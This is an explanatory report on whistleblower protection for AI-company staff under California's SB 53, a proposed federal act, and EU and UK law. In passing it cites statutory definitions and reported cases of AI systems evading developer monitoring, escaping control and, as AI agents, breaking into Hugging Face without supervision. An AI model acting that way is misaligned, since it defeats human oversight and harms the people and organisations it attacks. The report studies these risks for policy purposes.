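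These records would still miss everyone who never reported. An independent researcher could find them by asking a random sample of staff at each company whether they had seen a serious danger in the past year, whether they had reported it and, if not, why. If enough people answered, a random sample would avoid the main weakness of surveys that rely on volunteers. The survey would show whether a low number of reports meant that staff had seen few dangers or that they had seen many and kept quiet. Repeating it every six months would also show whether a widely reported dismissal had made the remaining staff more afraid to speak.

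## Which warnings does United States law protect today?

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. No general federal law forbids a private company to fire someone for warning about a danger. The legal think tank LawAI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of federal laws that protect particular groups, such as railroad and food-processing workers. AI staff depend mostly on the law in California, where most of the leading American developers are based, and on federal rules that Congress wrote for other purposes. Under all of these laws, an accurate warning can go unprotected because of who gave it, what kind of danger it concerned or who received it.

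### Section 1102.5 and reports of lawbreaking

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but not contractors. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) requires an employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. She can be mistaken about the violation, but she must have a law in mind that the company may have broken. She can tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or testify before a public body holding an inquiry. The section does not list journalists, campaigners or outside evaluators as recipients.

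The section applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", which defeats the "duty speech" argument that employers can use against safety researchers. The section also forbids a company from punishing someone because the company believes she has gone to the authorities or may do so. A company can therefore be liable even if it fires the wrong person while looking for a regulator's source.

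An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. A court or agency may also order the company to restore her job and benefits, according to a workplace notice from CSUSB, a California state university. The penalty is trivial for a large AI company, but a claim for lost pay is a more serious threat because a senior researcher can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

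The section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". Read literally, this exception could let a company fire a whistleblower for the documents she attached to her report, though not for the report itself. A court might well reject such a broad reading, because evidence of wrongdoing at an AI company will often include technical details, but an employee can't count on that.

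### How SB 53 turned safety promises into law

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made section 1102.5 more useful without changing its wording. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking any of these rules is a violation of law, so section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach, whatever her job is. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's major success for whistleblowers.

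A dispute from September 2026 shows how this can help an employee who is worried about a danger. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, according to The Midas Project, OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had released its Astra models without doing so. An employee who feared that the company could lose control of a model would find that hard to prove, but could much more easily show that the company had promised an assessment and that nobody could find it on the company's website.

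### Who can report a danger that breaks no law?

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits this protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after model weights are stolen or control of a model is lost. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

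Nobody yet knows how many people this covers. LawAI says a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because protecting the weights reduces the risk of such an incident. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. Contractors are excluded, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

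Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected every employee, as well as contractors and board members. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed the protection in early September 2025, shortly before it passed, according to San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about economic harm from insiders revealing proprietary information. Limiting which employees can report is a poor way to address this reasonable concern, because a safety researcher usually knows more secrets than a product engineer does, and neither may give them to a newspaper under SB 53. The list of permitted recipients does more to protect secrets than the list of covered employees.

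The employer must also be a frontier developer. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown since, as companies train larger models. Companies don't always publish how much computation they use, so some employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

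- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. A model that helped a criminal carry out a huge cyberattack would not qualify if the criminal directed it throughout. LawAI also notes that a model might threaten hundreds of lives in separate accidents without any "single incident" reaching the threshold. The law excludes risks from lawful federal government activities too, which could matter for military uses of AI.

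The statute protects covered employees who report a "foreseeable" risk before anything goes wrong, although the San Francisco Public Press reported that employees are mostly protected only after someone has been hurt. Most of the critical safety incidents the statute lists do involve harm that has already happened, but that list determines which employees are covered. Employees who report a risk have to estimate how bad an unprecedented accident would be, which is difficult. "Reasonable cause to believe" doesn't require proof that 51 people would be hurt, but LawAI worries that such a high threshold will discourage people who can't work out whether they have met it.

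California's law might not have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and warned about it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the break-in triggered none of the state's disclosure rules. The law covers this kind of event, since AI agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision. But the employee would also have needed reason to believe that one such attack could do more than $1 billion in damage or seriously injure more than 50 people. A break-in at a site for sharing AI models might not meet that threshold, though she could have argued that the same agents might next attack a hospital or a bank.

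OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Governor of California's announcement of AI laws signed on 30 September, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), highlights new rules on subjects such as workplace surveillance and gene synthesis but mentions no such change.

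### Where the report can go, and what happens next

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The statute doesn't define a federal authority, and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation of law to any government agency, including that office, but SB 53 doesn't protect her if she tells the office about a danger that breaks no law.

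The attorney general may be unable to do much about such a danger. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal agency with established authority over these risks. The attorney general can pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. California's public records law does not give outsiders access to the report. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports from covered employees, which should provide some of the first official figures on warnings from inside AI companies.

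SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. For reports that qualify, the monthly updates improve on OpenAI's own policy, which sets no deadline for reviewing safety concerns.

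The channel has two weaknesses. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but if the company discovers who she is and retaliates, she has a claim under SB 53 only if she can show reasonable cause for her belief. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her, which could be easy if only a small team works on the subject.

If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report was a contributing factor, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can award lawyers' fees. It can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend that order. For someone whose visa depends on her job, such an order could be more valuable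 than money.

*California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, mentions penalties of up to $1 million alongside the employee's right to sue. Under the statute, those penalties apply to breaches of the duties on publishing, incident reports and safety frameworks, not to retaliation. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking a proper filing deadline and proper remedies.

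### Federal rules on fraud, secrets and working conditions

Several federal rules cover AI employees even though Congress and the regulators did not write them with AI in mind.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of publicly traded companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders, some other frauds and violations of SEC rules | A manager, a federal agency or Congress | Job back, lost pay and other losses |
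| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | People who report to the SEC | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC | Job back and double the lost pay; a reward in some cases |
| SEC rule against impeding reports | Anyone with such information | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC | The SEC can penalise the company |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Any individual | Trade secrets, to report a suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade secret claims and charges, but no protection from dismissal |
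| National Labor Relations Act (1935) | Most private employees, but not supervisors | Shared complaints about pay and working conditions | Colleagues, the employer and often outsiders, including the press | Job back and lost pay |

The securities laws protect investors, so a warning about AI qualifies for protection under them only if it also reports something like fraud. For example, a company might tell investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release. An employee who knows that it skipped those tests may reasonably believe that it misled investors. Her case is much less clear if she knows only that the tests were too weak to detect the danger.

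The SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency about possible violations. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's contracts in 2024 relied on the rule. Like Dodd-Frank, it can apply to private companies, because they also sell securities to investors and employees.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions. A group of safety researchers who complained that managers punished people for raising concerns would have a fairly good argument that their complaint was about working conditions. A petition asking the company to slow down its research would have a weaker one, because it is mainly about the danger to the public. Many petitions mix the two subjects. Senior researchers who manage teams may count as supervisors, whom the act does not protect.

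### What changed when Anthropic went public

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its employees gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which employees of Google and Meta already had. The main benefit is that the act covers reports to a manager, whereas the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that Dodd-Frank does not cover an employee who reports only inside the company. An Anthropic employee who tells her manager that the company has misled shareholders about its safety testing can now have a federal claim if the company fires her, even if she never contacted the SEC.

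A listed company also has to publish regular reports for investors, so its staff have more official statements to compare with what they see at work. But a company that describes a danger honestly is not deceiving its shareholders, so if Anthropic tells investors that its models could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, an employee who agrees has no fraud to report. A stock market listing therefore gives more protection to employees who think their company is hiding a risk than to those who think it is openly taking one.

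### Which silencing clauses can a company still enforce?

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. As Gantt, a Harvard law student, points out, companies therefore can't escape the law with a broad non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement. Section 1102.5 bans any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports of lawbreaking but doesn't mention contracts. Employees not covered by SB 53 may therefore have to persuade a judge that enforcing the contract would be against public policy, an argument that LawAI notes courts sometimes accept.

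Other California rules limit what a company can stop its staff from telling the public. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), an employment law guide, explains that a non-disparagement clause is unenforceable unless it makes an exception for information about unlawful acts in the workplace. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 232.5* (2026), an employer may not require its staff to keep their working conditions secret or punish them for discussing those conditions. Neither rule clearly covers a researcher who wants to say that a lawful product is too dangerous to release.

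Under these rules, OpenAI could therefore still use much of the non-disparagement clause from its 2024 exit papers if it added the required exceptions. A former employee could report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a possible fraud to the SEC, and could talk about workplace harassment. But the clause could still stop her from telling a newspaper that OpenAI's safety work was poor. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause on public policy grounds, but no statute described here guarantees that.

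SB 53 doesn't mention vested equity either. If a company cancelled someone's vested equity because she had gone to the attorney general, she could argue that this was retaliation, a word the statute doesn't define. If it cancelled the equity because she had criticised the company in public, she would have to rely on other legal grounds, such as the terms of her equity agreement.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain enforceable for most purposes. They can prohibit an employee from giving model weights, training methods or unpublished test results to a journalist or a competitor, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not give her immunity if she does.

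### A safety researcher goes to the attorney general

Suppose a researcher in California tests a frontier developer's new model and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company's safety framework still allows the model's release, and the company has made no false statement about the risk. The researcher tells the attorney general, and the company fires her.

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect her, because she has no reason to think that the company has broken a law. SB 53 probably does protect her. Someone who tests models for such dangers should be a covered employee even on a narrow reading, and the statute lists biological weapons. She would need good grounds to believe that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured in one attack, but expert-level help with such a weapon might well be enough. The company also couldn't use her confidentiality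 agreement to forbid the report.

If the model instead gave equally good help with conventional explosives, which are not on the list, she would be unprotected unless she could identify a law that the company had broken. The same would be true if she reported that the model makes vulnerable users emotionally dependent on it and contributes to psychotic episodes, an example Gantt uses to show how much SB 53 leaves out.

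She might not be safe giving the attorney general the test results themselves. They may contain trade secrets, and federal immunity covers a disclosure made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but she doesn't suspect a violation. If the company sued her over the documents, she could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation under SB 53, but the statute doesn't settle whether it would be. She would run less risk by describing the danger and letting the attorney general ask the company for the evidence.

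New York and Illinois protect reports of danger as well as of lawbreaking, and they require less of employees than California does. New York has no 50-person threshold for harm, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Its law also covers contractors. When New York adopted its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, it left whistleblowers to rely on this existing protection. Illinois requires only a good-faith belief in the danger. An employee who works remotely may therefore have different rights from a colleague on the same team.

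### A product engineer talks to a journalist

Suppose an engineer who designs the chatbot's interface hears about the same test and tells a reporter. He is probably not a covered employee, because managing catastrophic risks isn't part of his job. Even if he were, SB 53 wouldn't protect him, because it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and LawAI points out that it makes no explicit exception for imminent danger. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect him either, both because the danger involves no violation of law and because a reporter is not a permitted recipient.

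He could argue that his dismissal violated an established public policy, a claim that comes from court decisions rather than a statute. Gantt suggests that an employee who disclosed a serious risk might win this way, but LawAI warns that the outcome depends so much on the court and the facts that even a lawyer can struggle to predict it. A claim based on working conditions would be stronger if he and his colleagues had complained together that managers were pressing them to rush safety work. But if he spoke only about the biological weapon, the company could probably fire him legally, and it could sue him if he revealed confidential information.

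The engineer would be better off telling the safety researcher, whom SB 53 would protect for reporting the danger to the attorney general. If the engineer discovered that the company had broken its framework or misled the public about the test, he could also report the violation to a government agency under section 1102.5. The public would have to rely on the agency to act or publish the information.

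### An employee shares material with an evaluator

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni in autumn 2026. They attribute their dismissals to their contacts with outside safety organisations, while the company cites the mishandling of sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 directly protects a disclosure to METR. METR is a private organisation, not a federal authority, and its staff don't have authority over OpenAI's employees. A federal agency that tests AI models would probably qualify. A researcher could therefore have more legal protection when she warns the government than when she gives the same warning to the evaluator her company has hired to investigate.

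If OpenAI authorised everything Korbak shared, he broke no rule, but that alone wouldn't make the dismissal illegal. An at-will employer can dismiss someone over a misunderstanding. Korbak would need to show that OpenAI dismissed him for a reason the law forbids, or broke a contract that limited its right to dismiss him.

The researchers' conversations inside OpenAI may matter more legally than those outside it. All three worked on safety and may well count as covered employees. If one of them had told a manager that falling monitorability created a catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI was violating its safety framework, SB 53 would probably protect that report. The researcher could then argue that OpenAI's objection to the outside conversations was a pretext for punishing the internal warning. But the researchers have not publicly said that they were dismissed for such a warning, and general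 disagreement about safety might be too vague to qualify.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company promised an evaluator certain information and then withheld it, an employee could report that to the attorney general. But she would have no clear protection if she gave the evaluator the information herself without permission.

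The evaluators are even less protected. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, so METR could too. But SB 53 wouldn't stop the company from ending METR's access to its models afterwards.

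## What would the proposed federal act add, and what does European law offer?

California law protects an engineer outside the safety team who tells the government about a dangerous model only if the company may have broken a law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would change that. Senator Grassley introduced it as S.1792 on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version, H.R.3460.

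### Who and what the bill would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It also sets no minimum amount of computing power for the AI systems it covers, so it would protect both a product engineer at OpenAI and a nurse who warns about her hospital's AI diagnostic system. It excludes common products that merely contain AI, such as word processors.

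A covered person could report conduct that she reasonably believes to be any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain state-of-the-art AI.

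The second item would fill the largest gap in current law. Unlike SB 53, the federal bill sets no minimum number of victims and has no list of weapons, so it could cover a tester who found that a model gives expert help with conventional explosives. The third item describes the kind of weakness Aschenbrenner said he reported to OpenAI's board.

However, the bill's wording on an appropriate response could cause trouble. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however cosmetic. The wording is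 especially awkward for early warnings, because an employee who tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it can hardly say that the company has already failed to deal with it.

She could take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or someone with authority to investigate or act. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. It does not protect a report to a journalist, a campaign group or an evaluator such as METR, so it would not have directly covered Korbak's conversations with METR.

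### From a complaint to a court

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, which would follow the existing procedure for airline safety whistleblowers. She would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, and she had not delayed the case in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury decide.

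Under the bill, an employee can sue only after complaining to the department, and the airline procedure allows just 90 days to do that, so someone who spent a year looking for a lawyer might be unable to sue. The time limits for the lawsuit itself are much longer. It can be filed up to six years after the retaliation or three years after the employee learned the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean that the later of the first two deadlines applies, which is probably right, since the ten-year limit would otherwise have no purpose.

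An employee who won her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and no employer could force her into arbitration first. Under the act, OpenAI could not have used its 2024 exit agreement, had it still been in force, to punish a former employee for warning Congress about a danger. It might still have used the agreement against someone who criticised the company in a newspaper.

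### Where the bill stands

S.1792 went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, and *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, a page from the legislative tracker PolicySoup, listed no hearings or other activity.

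In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections as the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, but the announcement lists none of the provisions, so it doesn't show whether the amendment survived. The negotiators worked from the versions that the Senate committee approved in June and the House passed in July, so they would probably have had to add the separate Senate amendment themselves.

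The OpenAI dismissals brought more political pressure but no known progress on S.1792. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, Constantin reported. The White House had already chosen voluntary commitments. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord in which AI companies' commitments include working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch notes that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but an employee can't sue a company for breaking a moral commitment.

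### The link to pre-emption of state law

Whistleblower protection has become part of a dispute over pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law. In mid-2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would subject frontier developers to federal rules on transparency, incident reports and outside audits. In return, it would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

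The draft's whistleblower section protects only employees who report violations of federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this a serious defect because California law already protects such reports. He adds that Trahan's office has signalled some willingness to fix it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also lacks SB 53's requirement for an anonymous internal reporting channel.

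The forum expects pre-emption to affect frontier AI laws such as SB 53 most. If a court found all of SB 53 pre-empted, California's safety staff would lose their right to report catastrophic risks that involve no lawbreaking, and the draft would give them no substitute. A court might spare the whistleblower provisions on the ground that they regulate how a company treats its staff, not how it develops models. Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive because it applies to every industry.

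Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026) describes it in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. It would set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

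Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law must pre-empt state rules because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. A coalition of whistleblower groups backed S.1792 in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), but wrote that such protections "must never be traded for preemption". Congress could avoid the dispute by passing S.1792 alone, since the bill doesn't override any state AI law.

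### The amendments that AIWI proposes

Gitau and colleagues support the bill, but in July 2026 they proposed a long list of changes. They would delete the words about an appropriate response, leaving a test close to the one that has applied to federal employees for decades.

The amendment would also protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. Outside evaluators often work with a developer as unpaid partners, so they are neither its employees nor its contractors. Under the amendment, METR's staff could report to the government that a developer had published only its favourable test results, and would have a claim if the developer punished them. Congress and the courts have widened protection this way before. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects the employees of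 a listed company's contractors. However, the amendment would not protect employees who report to evaluators.

Another change would extend the federal bill's protection to people who report violations of state AI laws. The current bill would not necessarily protect a researcher who reported that her employer had broken SB 53, although section 1102.5 would. This change would be much less useful if Congress also pre-empted those state laws.

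The bill does not protect employees who refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting an employee who disobeys an order that she reasonably believes would violate federal law or a state AI law, such as an order to falsify a report to a regulator. They would also protect people who lawfully help a colleague make a report, so the product engineer who passes what he knows to a safety researcher would have his own claim.

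Gitau and colleagues' harshest proposals would add fines and prison terms to the bill, under which a company that retaliates pays only what it owes the employee. They estimate that a $600,000 payout would mean little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Individuals could be fined up to $10,000, and those who knowingly and wilfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. Since the bill exists largely to protect such reports, the higher maximum could apply in many ordinary cases.

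Several amendments address pressures specific to AI staff. Double back pay would explicitly include equity, because courts disagree about whether employees can recover unvested shares. Withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship in response to a report would count as retaliation, and the worker could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continued. Another amendment would ban agreements that discourage reports, even if the company never enforced them.

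Finally, Gitau and colleagues' proposal would protect some employees who go public. An employee would qualify if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Public disclosure of classified information would remain unprotected.

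### Objections to broader protection

The most obvious concern is that the bill could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold answer that S.1792 protects reports only to the government or inside the company, so it would not protect anyone who gave secrets to a competitor. This addresses the company's concern, but employees may still be at risk. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that it does not cover an employee who disclosed secret test results about a danger that breaks no law. Congress could prevent this by extending the existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to cover reports of danger.

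Security leaks are harder to rule out. The bill would let an employee give any member of Congress a report that explains how to steal a model's weights, but it would not set rules for how that office must store the report. If she described the weakness only in general terms, the recipient might not be able to tell whether she was right. It would be safer to send the details to an agency with technical staff and a secure channel, and the bill could direct employees there without taking away their right to alert Congress.

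Some critics worry that "danger" is too vague. Bullock and Arnold reply that "substantial and specific" excludes highly speculative fears. The phrase also has three decades of case law behind it, though those cases concern government employment, not forecasts about future AI. A researcher who could show that a model had broken out of a test environment would have a fairly strong case, while one who believed only that faster research would eventually end in disaster would probably have a weak one. The problem is worst under the amendment on public disclosure, because the employee would have to judge whether a danger was imminent before publishing information that she couldn't take back.

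Employers may also fear that a poor performer who expects to be fired will make a report first to gain protection. The bill protects only reports based on a reasonable belief, and an employer that would have fired the employee anyway can still win. But defending a lawsuit is expensive, so a company might keep or pay off a bad employee instead. A proposal by Gitau and colleagues would increase that pressure by presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 or so cases, which suggests that filing a complaint doesn't guarantee success. But many of those cases failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, so the figure doesn't show how many complaints were abusive.

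Bullock and Arnold also stress the bill would not delay any product or require any safety procedure. They point out that some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, including Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to similar protections in a version of SB 53.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic lobby against such laws?

Critics have accused both companies of lobbying against laws that contain whistleblower protections. OpenAI opposed at least one such bill, SB 1047, arguing in an August 2024 letter to Senator Wiener that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models. The company denies having opposed SB 53.

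The accusation is weaker against Anthropic, which asked for changes to SB 1047 and then told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 the company endorsed SB 53.

Neither company is publicly known to have opposed S.1792, and Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial resistance from industry in June 2025. OpenAI has since supported mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but that doesn't show whether it supports whistleblower protection. A company can also oppose a broad AI law without objecting to its whistleblower section, but if the law is defeated, that section is lost too.

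### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, consumer protection and data privacy. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that act.

The directive protects reports of lawbreaking, not of danger as such. However, Article 5 counts conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule, even when it is technically lawful, and Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose to the public. An employee who thinks her company has ignored such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach. Her case is weaker if the model is unreleased, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research and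 testing before a model reaches the market. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and job applicants. Outside evaluators probably qualify. The directive also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower, and it lists cancelling a contract early as an example of retaliation. A developer could therefore be breaking the law if it ended an evaluation firm's contract because one of the firm's staff had gone to a regulator, whereas SB 53 has no such rule.

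Employees may report internally or go straight to authorities such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 the office opened an online tool that lets people report breaches and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not cover breaches of the AI Act as such, so users had to rely mainly on anonymity or on protection under other EU rules.

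Article 15 of the directive also protects people who go public, if they meet one of these conditions:

- they have reported to an authority, and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in complex cases;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as irreversible damage;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or had little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

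A person who meets the directive's conditions may lawfully reveal trade secrets if she has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to expose the breach. Like S.1792, the directive forbids contracts that waive its protections, including arbitration agreements made before a dispute.

European protections are of limited use to most staff of American AI companies. Employees bring claims under the national law of a member state, so someone OpenAI fires in San Francisco could hardly rely on these protections. She could send the AI Office information about a model sold in Europe, but she would need American law to protect her job.

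### Britain

Britain left the EU before the directive's deadline and relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The act protects workers who reveal that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if nobody has broken a law. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show the danger and that revealing it is in the public interest.

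The word "likely" could be a problem for warnings about future AI. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a different kind of wrongdoing, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't think catastrophe is likely by that definition. But she could argue that the act refers to danger rather than harm, and that a 10% chance of death already puts people in danger.

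Workers can report to their employer, to a regulator on an official list, or to a member of Parliament. They can sometimes go to the press too, but generally only if they have already told their employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. They must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably in all the circumstances. If the matter is "exceptionally serious", they don't have to report it elsewhere first. A model that could help kill thousands of people would probably qualify.

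This matters for Google DeepMind, whose London staff have complained about contracts that limit what they can say. The act voids any agreement insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. An employee who tells a newspaper about a grave danger may therefore be protected in London but not in California, although she would have to convince a tribunal that going to the press was reasonable.

British law is weaker in other respects. It generally doesn't cover people who are genuinely self-employed, and an evaluator's staff usually have rights only against their own employer, not against the company whose model they test. A dismissal is automatically unfair only if the employee's report was the main reason for it, which is harder to show than that the report contributed. If she wins on that ground, her compensation has no upper limit.

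### The four systems compared

| | California | Federal bill (not law) | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | All employees for lawbreaking; mainly safety staff for dangers | Employees and contractors, current or former | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Employees and many other workers |
| Danger that breaks no law | Catastrophic risks only | "Substantial and specific" danger that the company has not handled appropriately | Not as such, but AI Act duties cover some dangers | Likely danger to anyone's health or safety |
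| Official recipients | Any government agency for lawbreaking; attorney general or a federal authority for dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | National authorities, AI Office | Listed regulators, members of Parliament |
| Going public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected on conditions | Protected on conditions |
| Outside evaluators | Not protected against the developer | Only if they are the developer's contractors | Probably protected | Usually not protected against the developer |
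| Main remedies | Damages, legal fees, court orders | Job back, double lost pay, damages | Set by each country, with full compensation | Compensation without a cap; possible return to the job |

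## How do courts and investigators decide whether a dismissal was retaliation?

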